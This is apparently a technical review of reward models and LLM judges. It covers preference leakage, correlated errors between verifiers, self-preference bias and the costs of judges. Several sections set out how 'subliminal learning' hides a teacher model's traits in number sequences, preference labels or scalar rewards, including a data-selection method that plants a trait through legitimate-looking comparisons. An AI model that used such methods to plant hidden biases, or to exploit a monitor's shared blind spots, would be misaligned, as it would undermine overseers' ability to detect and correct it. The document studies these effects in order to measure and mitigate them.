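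A model can rank higher on a benchmark it generated. *RankJudge* (2026) tested 21 judges on conversations generated by GPT-5.5, then repeated the test with conversations generated by Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh, and Opus rose from eleventh to third. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times. A developer who uses a benchmark to pick a scorer should check which model generated it.

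One remedy is to use unrelated judges for training and evaluation. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) describes a search-ranking system built this way. An independent judge gave a large ranking model a score of 0.577 and a smaller model trained from it 0.771. According to the paper, the larger model may have learned quirks of the judge that supplied its labels, which did not help it with a different judge. But the two judges come from the Yi-1.5 and Llama 3 families, which the paper says probably share pretraining text and therefore some biases.

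### Leakage into a reward model with a linear head

These experiments used judges that compare responses directly, but a reward model with a linear head could acquire the same bias from its labels. GPT-4o judged the comparisons used to train many of Malik and colleagues' reward models. Their policy was the SFT version of Tülu 3, whose fine-tuning data came partly from GPT-4o's responses. The policy may therefore write a little like GPT-4o, and the reward models may have learned to give such writing higher scores.

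Part of this bias would be harmless during training. If every response from the policy got the same bonus for sounding like GPT-4o, the bonus would cancel in best-of-N sampling and in GRPO. The bias would distort a comparison between two policies if only one had trained on GPT-4o's text. It would also be harmful within a single run if some responses sounded more like GPT-4o than others, because training would push the policy further towards that style.

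Some overlap in training data can help. Malik and colleagues found that policies improved more when the reward model's training prompts resembled those in the PPO run. The risk comes from sharing the source of the answers and judgments.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Filtering the text may not be enough to stop a bias from spreading. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a language model can acquire another's traits from data with no visible connection to them, an effect they named subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard experiment:

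1. A system prompt tells a model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues thousands of number sequences, and software discards any output that contains something other than numbers.
3. Researchers fine-tune a student on the remaining sequences. It starts from the same base model as the teacher and never sees the prompt about owls.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often says owls.

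The strength of the effect depends a lot on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained students on about 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that favored cats. A student trained by updating all its weights named cats 3% of the time, while one trained with a rank-1 LoRA adapter did so 87% of the time. Penalties that keep the weights close to their original values also strengthened the transfer, so limiting how much a model can change does not prevent it.

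Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting points, and their theory offered a reason. In a simplified version, let $\delta$ be the small change in weights that gives the teacher its trait, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives that converts a small change in weights into a change in outputs. A student that starts from the same weights without $\delta$ has outputs that differ from the teacher's by about $J\delta$. One gradient step to reduce the squared difference changes its weights by $\eta J^\top J\delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The product of this change with $\delta$ is

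$$\delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\delta) = \eta\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's trait, and normally moves toward it, even if the training inputs are only numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so this guarantee no longer holds.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the owl prompt shifts the teacher's hidden states in a fairly constant direction, and that fine-tuning on the numbers produces a similar shift in the student. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost nothing transferred. Different models represent the same concept with different directions, which would explain why a trait rarely transfers between them.

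### A shared starting point helps but isn't necessary

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) overturned the view that the models must start from the same weights. The study used two sets of small models, Pythia and OLMo, that differ in their initial random weights, their pretraining data or both. Tang, Anand and Paulo pretrained some of the Pythia models themselves, because the released versions meant to differ only in their initial weights turned out not to. They compared students of a biased teacher with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table gives the share of students whose preference for the animal exceeded that of every control, and the typical gain among those students.

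| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different pretraining text | 37% | 2.1 |
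| OLMo, different initial weights, same pretraining text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer was clearly greater than chance in every row, though far weaker than between copies of the same model. The OLMo rows are the most direct evidence on shared pretraining text. Transfer was slightly stronger between models that shared this text than between models that shared initial weights, but some transfer remained between models that shared neither.

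Part of the explanation is that the signal can be very simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only the teacher's frequency for each number. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. An unrelated model can also learn a preference for certain numbers.

The effect could be smaller in practice. The detailed experiments used models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and in many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models, the students had trained for so long that they got worse at ordinary text.

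### Hidden traits in preference labels

Most of these experiments train the student on text from the teacher. A reward model passes on only a score, and each comparison used to train it records only one choice. Fewer experiments test these narrower channels.

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had an unbiased student, Qwen2.5 7B, write five number lists for each prompt. The judge was the same model with a prompt saying that it loved a certain animal. It chose the best and worst lists by comparing how likely each list was with and without the animal prompt. The researchers then used DPO to train one copy of the student on these choices and another on the reversed choices.

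When the judge was prompted to love lions, the first copy showed a stronger preference for lions than the second on 96% of the test questions. The figure was 82% for cats but only 52% for pandas, about chance. Labels alone can carry a trait, at least between copies of one model. But this judging method was unusually well suited to transferring a trait, because subtracting the unprompted probabilities isolated the effect of the animal. When the labels came instead from the prompted model's stated choice between two lists, the figures fell to 12% for lions, 0% for cats and 34% for pandas, so the trait did not transfer in the intended direction.

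A trait can also hide in real preference data. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* introduced a method called logit-linear selection, which changes neither the responses nor the labels. It gives each existing comparison the weight

$$w = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x,s)}{\pi(y_l\mid x,s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}$$

where $s$ is a system prompt that describes the trait and $\pi$ is the teacher. The weight is high if the prompt makes the teacher lean further towards the response that people preferred. The method keeps only the comparisons with the highest weights. Each one is a legitimate human choice that appears unrelated to the trait, but the slight leanings add up over thousands of them.

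This kind of transfer can occur between unrelated models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to select the comparisons, then trained it and four unrelated models on them with DPO. The trait was stronger than after training on a random selection. Feng and colleagues found that a larger $\beta$ in DPO, which holds the policy closer to the reference model, strengthened this transfer, and that a small enough $\beta$ prevented it.

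The same comparisons could in principle train a reward model with a linear head. Developers routinely filter preference data with a language model, so they could introduce a milder version of this bias by accident.

### Hidden traits in a scalar reward

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested the case closest to an ordinary reward model. The student models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, wrote lists of numbers or invented words and were trained with GRPO on one score per list, the log-probability that a judge gave to the list. The judge was another copy of the student's own model, made to prefer one animal. A second run used a judge that preferred a different animal, and they measured how far the students' preferences moved apart between the two runs.

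Transfer was detectable in 18 of 46 usable settings, always towards the judge's animal. Replacing both judges' scores with their average eliminated the effect in the two settings tested, although the policy changed as much as before. So the trait was transferred through the difference between the judges' scores.

To a first approximation, one training step changes the student's preference $B$ by

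$$\Delta B \approx \eta\sum_i A(c_i)\,k(c_i)$$

where $A(c_i)$ is the advantage of list $c_i$, and $k(c_i)$ measures how much $B$ rises when that list becomes more likely. The judge's quirk has an effect only if it gives high scores to lists with a high $k$. With invented words, for instance, judges gave higher scores to strings that shared letters with their animal's name, and for many pairs of animals, making such strings more likely also moved the student towards that animal.

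Judges based on other models also had quirks, but they favoured different lists. With a judge from the other model family, Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of the 46 settings. They also found none in 16 tests with 8-billion-parameter judges, including judges from the student's own family. When the judge gives a single score per response, a close match between the two models therefore seems to matter much more than belonging to the same family.

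The effects were small. Where transfer occurred, it changed the odds of one animal's name against the other's by 2% to 18%, and it rarely changed which animal the students named. In a further experiment, a judge told to love being harsh made a Qwen student more likely to describe itself as harsh, but shifted its implied choices between harsh and gentle by less than one percentage point.

A reward model with a linear head might pass on less than these judges did, though none of these studies tested one. The judges' scores came directly from the probabilities of the student's text, while a linear head learns its scores from comparisons. A reward model copied from the policy's checkpoint has the close match that helped hidden traits transfer, but the policy already has any trait the copy inherited. The copy could newly pass on only the traits it acquired when it was trained to score, so the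 source of its comparisons is worth checking even when the two models are closely related.

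## Measuring whether a verifier misses the errors of models like itself

Researchers can test whether a reward model misses the policy's mistakes by using questions with known answers. They count the wrong answers a verifier accepts and check whether it accepts more when the answers come from its own model or a closely related one. Nearly all of these studies use judges that write out a verdict, so they give only indirect evidence about reward models with a linear head.

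### Verifier gain

Suppose a policy answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers. The verifier then accepts 54 correct answers. How many of the 40 wrong answers it accepts depends on its false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers it accepts.

| False acceptance rate | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are correct | Verifier gain |
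|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54 | 8 | 87% | 27 points |
| 50% | 54 | 20 | 73% | 13 points |
| 90% | 54 | 36 | 60% | 0 points |

Verifier gain is the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the policy's accuracy without a verifier:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)f} - a$$

Here $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $t$ is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and $f$ is its false acceptance rate. For a given policy, the gain depends only on the ratio $t/f$. A stricter verifier that accepts 45% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones gives the same 27-point gain as the verifier in the top row, but the policy has to generate twice as many answers for each one that passes.

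Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* to predict how much a policy improves if it keeps answering until the verifier accepts an answer. They tested the prediction on all 144 pairings of 12 models, with up to three or ten attempts per question. Predicted and actual gains correlated more closely when the policy had up to ten attempts. The match can't be exact, because the formula pools all the questions. On a question that the policy almost never gets right, sampling usually continues until the verifier accepts a wrong answer.

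A verifier's overall accuracy is less informative than the share of errors it misses. If the policy is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts every answer is 90% accurate but catches none of the errors.

A reward model with a linear head can act as this kind of verifier if a developer sets a minimum score for acceptance. Best-of-N sampling and PPO don't use such a threshold, but wrong answers that outscore right ones are still a problem for both.

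### Self, same-family and cross-family verification

Lu and colleagues studied 37 models from seven families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks covering maths, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, common sense and factual knowledge. The main comparison used 21 chat and reasoning models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Each model solved the problems and then judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models in other families. It wrote out its reasoning before each verdict.

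Models that solved more problems were also more accurate verifiers overall, but they had higher false acceptance rates on their own answers and on answers from their own family, and slightly lower rates on answers from other families. Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other families. Self-verification produced almost no gain for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest families.

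Part of this pattern comes from differences in the solvers' accuracy. If a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, keeping only the answers it accepts raises accuracy from 60% to 87% for a weaker policy, but only from 90% to 98% for a stronger one. A strong model that checks itself is checking an accurate solver with little room to improve, while many of the solvers it checks from other families are weaker.

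The false acceptance rates avoid this problem but have a related one. A strong model's few mistakes are probably on hard questions, where any verifier might miss them.

The family labels are also imprecise. The DeepSeek models in the experiment are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on text from its R1 model, so some pairs labeled cross-family share pretraining. This would tend to hide some of the effect of that pretraining.

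Gains also depended heavily on the type of task, and were highest on Sudoku, logic problems and maths. Checking a completed Sudoku grid takes far less work than filling it in, whereas checking a fact usually requires knowing it already. Self-verification produced little gain on any of the benchmarks.

### Solutions that resemble the verifier's own

Lu and colleagues also measured similarity directly, without relying on family labels. They took the three smallest models from each of the four families and embedded every solution as a vector with a separate text-embedding model. They defined the similarity of two models as the average cosine similarity between their solutions to the same problems. The models formed 24 pairs within families and 108 across them.

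Verifiers accepted more of a solver's wrong answers as the solver's solutions became more similar to their own, both within and across model families. Verifier gain also fell as similarity rose across families, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear trend.

As a check, they measured similarity using the log-probability that the verifier assigns to the solver's text instead of embeddings. Some text is easy for every model to predict, so they subtracted each solver's average across all verifiers. False acceptance again rose with similarity in both groups. As similarity increased, gain fell for cross-family pairs but rose very slightly for pairs within a family, so the evidence that similarity reduces gain comes from the cross-family pairs.

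### Reasoning training and models that already check themselves

Lu and colleagues compared the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 base models with versions that had gone through reasoning training. The training raised average solving accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3, and made the models much better at verifying other families' answers. But when verifying their own answers, the trained models had higher false acceptance rates and lower gains than the base models, even though they rejected fewer correct answers.

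Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models benefit little from a separate check because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

This explanation is plausible. If a model has already corrected the errors it can recognize, the ones that remain are mostly errors it can't recognize, and asking it to look again won't help. But the phrase count doesn't show that those checks caught anything, and the four families differ in many other ways. If the explanation is right, a reward model built from the same reasoning model would be useful only if it learned something new from its labels.

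### Preferential acceptance of a model's own errors

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, separated a verifier's leniency from its bias towards its own mistakes. They used five public datasets to test six models that answer questions about medical images. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones on average.

A high rate like this could just mean that the models accept almost anything. So Jin and colleagues collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had every model judge every answer without knowing which model wrote it. They then fitted a statistical model to the 122,364 verdicts:

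$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{P(\text{reject})} = v + g + d + s_v\,[\text{own answer}] + \text{question effects}$$

Here $v$ is the verifier's general leniency, $g$ is how convincing the generating model's errors are to verifiers in general, and $d$ is the dataset. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own answer and 0 otherwise, so $s_v$ measures the verifier's extra tendency to accept its own errors, and $e^{s_v}$ is an odds ratio.

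All six odds ratios were above 1, ranging from 2.32 to 8.53. If a verifier accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it would accept about 78% of comparable wrong answers of its own, and 8.53 means it would accept about 93%.

A model might also favour its own right answers, which would offset some of the harm. Jin and colleagues measured both effects in a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The last two columns below show how many percentage points more often each model accepted its own answers than other models' answers.

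| Verifier | Odds ratio, own wrong answers (main test) | Extra acceptance, own wrong answers | Extra acceptance, own right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Lingshu 7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |

On average, the preference was 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers than for right ones, mainly because of Gemma, Lingshu and HuatuoGPT. For the other three, it was about equal or stronger for right answers. Even an equal increase in the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers usually makes a verifier less useful. In the earlier example, adding five points to both rates lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct from 87% to 85%.

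When the models answered the same questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, 79% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. This suggests that many of the accepted errors were ones the model would make again, and that the proposed answer's influence on the verifier isn't the main reason it accepts them. Jin and colleagues don't claim to have identified the mechanism.

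Such errors can persist when later work relies on the verdicts. When each model revised its answers over five rounds using its own feedback, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

These results concern a model's own errors, not those of related models. General-purpose text models may also behave differently. In a smaller comparison, Jin and colleagues found that false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on ordinary ones.

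### CAPA, a measure of shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues designed CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to remove this effect. They introduced it in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). For multiple-choice questions, it starts with the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities:

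$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o\mid x)\,p_2(o\mid x)$$

Here $D$ is the set of questions and $o$ runs over the options. The agreement expected by chance is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{1}{n_x-1}$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and $n_x$ is the number of options. This assumes that each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is then

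$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose there are four options and both models give the correct one an average probability of 0.7. Chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is 0.12/0.48 = 0.25. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. The researchers used multiple-choice versions of the same 8,707 questions to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to the judge.

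In one case, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across all the judges, the average correlation between a judge's similarity to a model and the score it gave that model was 0.84.

Much of that correlation reflects accuracy, since accurate models are also more similar to a capable judge. After controlling for the evaluated model's accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The lowest value came from Llama 3.3 70B, one of the largest judges.

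With no answer key, a judge has to rely on its own idea of the correct answer, so it will accept a mistake that it would make itself. The judges could have done this without recognizing anything familiar in the answers. Goel and colleagues caution that they have shown only a correlation. To test whether similarity is the cause, they would need a way to make a model less similar to a judge without making the model less capable.

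### Errors grow more alike as models improve

Goel and colleagues then divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models had higher CAPA, meaning their mistakes overlapped more even after adjusting for accuracy. Harder questions explained little of this increase. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which suggests that later training contributes to it.

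*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Models agreed more often on wrong answers if they shared a developer or architecture, and also if they were more accurate. Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee different errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

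*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. These correlations need more caution because the error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcomes. If all three answered 50% to every question, their errors would correlate perfectly, even if they were right that the outcomes were unpredictable.

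### Self-preference

Research on similar errors grew out of studies of self-preference, in which a judge rates its own text above equally good text from others. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found self-preference in leading models, and models that were better at recognizing their own text favoured it more. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports self-preference in reasoning models too. A judge may not need to recognize its own text to favour it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites work by Wataoka and colleagues in which judges gave higher scores to text they found predictable, whoever had written it.

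A judge may also favour its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths, coding and factual questions to separate the two explanations. They looked at pairs of answers in which only one was right. On maths problems, most of the preference was justified. When Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time, and the figure for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was 95%.

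In the rarer cases where its own answer was wrong and the other was right, the same Qwen model still chose its own answer 86% of the time on maths and 73% of the time on factual questions. More reasoning before the verdict generally reduced this tendency.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, pointed out that a model that fails a question may also be bad at judging answers to it. So they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much less often the judge chose the replacement. On factual questions, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 62%, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 0.3 points. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control.

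Other recent results also depend heavily on the judge:

- *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers after controlling for quality, and that GPT and Claude judges favoured their families. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias.
- *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three did neither.
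- In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 rated its own answers 1.09 points higher than others and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated its own 0.90 points lower. Apparent self-preference among the ten judges disappeared after controls for confounding factors, though labelling an answer as the judge's own did bias the scores.

Judges can favour answers from models in their own family even when they never see their own answers. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* found no detectable preference for a judge's own model in its data, but cites a study of four open-weight families in which judges favoured models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains that such comparisons also need to adjust for quality, because a family that writes better answers deserves higher scores.

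When a reward model is used to train a policy, it matters little whether its bias counts as self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues' control subtracts mistakes that the judge would accept from any model. This is the right way to isolate favouritism, but a reward model that accepts a common misconception will reinforce it in the policy, however many other models share it.

### Same-model checks that carry useful information

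A model's verdict on its own answer can still be informative. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions and then estimate the probability that their answer was correct. It evaluated these estimates using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

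| Model | Test | Confidence from average token probability | Confidence from self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) | 0.555 | 0.886 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.363 |

The self-check worked very well for Qwen on science questions but much less well on misconceptions. We would expect this if a self-check can catch a model's occasional mistakes but not falsehoods the model has learned, though Phalod warns that two benchmarks can't cleanly separate these two kinds of error. A simpler baseline, the answer's total log-probability rather than its per-token average, often did about as well as the self-check without another pass.

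How a developer asks for the check also affects how many errors the verifier misses. Jin and colleagues developed a procedure that first identifies a visual detail on which two possible answers differ. The same model then examines the image for that detail without seeing either answer, and a final step decides which answer the observation supports. This reduced false acceptance to about 40%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, rose from about 56% to 61%. The model's weights didn't change, so some of the original failures came from the way it checked answers.

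A different model often gives a better signal of whether an answer is correct, with little extra compute. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), Gorbett and Jana ran a second model on an answer in one forward pass and measured how improbable the answer's tokens were under that model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, this signal had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty. Pairs of similarly sized models from different families worked well.

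A second model doesn't always help. When Llama 3 8B answered trivia questions with a reference text, its own uncertainty scored 0.885, while the answer's improbability under Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.772. In one of the best same-size pairs on MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B checked OLMo 3 7B. Qwen was about 15 points more accurate, so its greater knowledge may explain part of that pair's success.

### Direct tests on linear heads and probes

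Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models with a linear head favour text from their own base models. They used reward models built from Tülu, Llama and Qwen to score responses from eight models to 977 prompts. Different reward models' scores aren't comparable, so they converted each prompt's scores to ranks and compared the ranks that different reward models gave the same model's responses. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses a similar method for medical judges. If outside judges rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the difference is two places, and the answer's quality cancels out.

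Each group of reward models slightly but significantly favoured responses from its own base model or lineage, on both preference datasets tested. Reward models trained on the Tülu comparisons also favoured Tülu's responses more than those trained on the Skywork comparisons did. The Tülu comparisons included responses from Tülu's SFT model, so the training data added to the effect of the starting checkpoint.

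The test used chat prompts without known correct answers. The reward models' preference for responses from related models may therefore reflect style, and the test can't show whether they accepted more of those models' factual errors.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, did measure mistakes, using linear probes on the hidden states of 15 models from five families. A probe trained to label claims as true or false is much like a linear head on a frozen network. If two verifiers have false acceptance rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

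$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two verifiers each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between these errors is 0.36, both verifiers accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and halving one verifier's false acceptance rate lowers it to 6.3%.

The experiments gave similar results. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Joint acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so choosing an accurate pair matters far more than choosing models from different families.

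Probes also made fewer shared errors than written verdicts (9.1% compared with 13.3%), but only because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of written verdicts, so reading the hidden states directly did not make the verifiers more independent.

Neither model in these pairs had written the claims. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output.

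They also propose a way to find some shared errors without labels, using pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two verifiers both accept both claims, they share an error. If this happens on 6 of 100 pairs, they jointly accept at least 6% of the false claims. But the method misses every case in which both verifiers accept the false claim and reject the true one.

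A trained reward model might miss fewer errors from models like itself than a prompted judge would, because training can teach it to recognise them. For example, Cobbe and colleagues trained their maths verifier with labels that marked its own generator's mistakes as wrong. Training on human comparisons can do this only when annotators notice the mistakes.

A direct test is to train reward models from two lineages on the same labels, set each one's threshold so that it accepts 90% of right answers, and have both score wrong answers from a policy of each lineage. Suppose the Llama-based reward model accepted 40% of the Llama policy's errors and 30% of the Qwen policy's, while the Qwen-based one accepted 30% of each. The Llama-based model would then accept 10 points more of the Llama policy's errors than could be explained by its general leniency or by a difference in how convincing the two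 policies' errors are. For a Llama policy that is right 60% of the time, switching to the Qwen-based reward model would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct from 77% to 82%.

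## Written verdicts, ensembles and outside checks

A developer who suspects that a reward model misses the policy's errors can change the reward model's starting checkpoint, combine several scorers, or use a judge that reasons in words before it scores. They can also compare the scores with evidence from outside the models, such as test results or new human labels. Several developers now use judges instead of linear heads for open-ended tasks, and use programs to check as much of the rest as they can.

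### How developers train a judge

Any capable language model can act as a judge if its prompt includes instructions for judging. Lambert reproduces an early prompt of this kind from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The judge must briefly compare two responses and then give a verdict of A, B or a tie, without favouring longer answers or the one that comes first.

Training the judge usually helps. Raychev and colleagues also compared their trained 4-billion-parameter judges with untrained ones. Training the verdict-only judge roughly doubled the policy's peak gold rating, from 476 to 961. For judges that reasoned first, training also raised the peak, but after the later decline the policy rated 41 points below one that had learned from an untrained judge.

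*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how Nvidia trained a judge with reinforcement learning:

1. The judge reads a conversation and two candidate responses.
2. It writes out the strengths and weaknesses of both, then gives each a helpfulness score and adds a score that ranks one against the other.
3. It does this eight times for each comparison.
4. GRPO makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely, where the reward depends on the scores and the ranking.

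This training often reinforces a poor analysis that happened to reach the right answer when the reward depends only on the verdict, because a judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 64.8% on seven benchmarks with a method designed to address this. Two judges with the same base model, trained only on outcomes, averaged 57.6% and 59.0%.

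*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a different solution, in which the judge writes its own rubric before comparing the responses. The judge learns from a copy of the same model that is also given a rubric written by experts, with a note of which response each criterion favours. After training, the judge works without the expert rubric.

A judge can also follow new instructions without retraining. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a judge that scores responses against principles the developer supplies. When tests revealed a weakness in the policy, Nvidia could keep the same judge and add data and principles that targeted the weakness. A reward model with a linear head can follow new principles this way only if it was trained to use principles included in its prompt.

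### What a written verdict costs

Unlike a linear head, a judge has to generate its reasoning token by token, and one that compares responses may have to do so many times for each prompt. For a group of eight responses, the common schemes need the following:

| Method | Work for eight responses |
|---|---|
| Linear head | 8 forward passes, no generated text |
| Judge compares each response with a fixed reference | 8 written comparisons |
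| Judge compares each response with the next, in a cycle | 8 written comparisons |
| Judge compares responses in tournament rounds | 20 written comparisons |
| Judge compares every pair | 28 written comparisons |

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes comparing every pair of responses to get a higher-quality signal. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) presents a method for training software agents that runs a tournament and turns the results into scores with a Bradley-Terry model, fitted separately for each task.

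Using a fixed reference takes less compute and gives every prompt a natural zero point, but the training signal can disappear. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), about Shopee's CompassMax-V3, describes a reward of 1 if the judge considers a response at least as good as the reference and 0 if it is worse. Once every response in a group meets that standard, they all get 1, so their advantages are zero and the comparison contributes nothing to the GRPO update. Using the judge's confidence in the reward partly avoids this problem, because two winning responses can still get different rewards.

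*AgentOmnia* (2026) calls this kind of scoring a primary bottleneck in training speed. Its system sends each response to the judge as soon as it is complete, without waiting for the rest of the batch. To make judging more efficient, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) penalizes the length of the judge's reasoning.

### Accuracy against usefulness as a reward

In 2025, a reward model with a linear head still had the best score on RewardBench 2, the benchmark from Malik and colleagues. The table compares its score with those of three judges.

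| Scorer | Type | Overall | Factuality | Exact instructions | Maths | Safety | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Linear head | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 |

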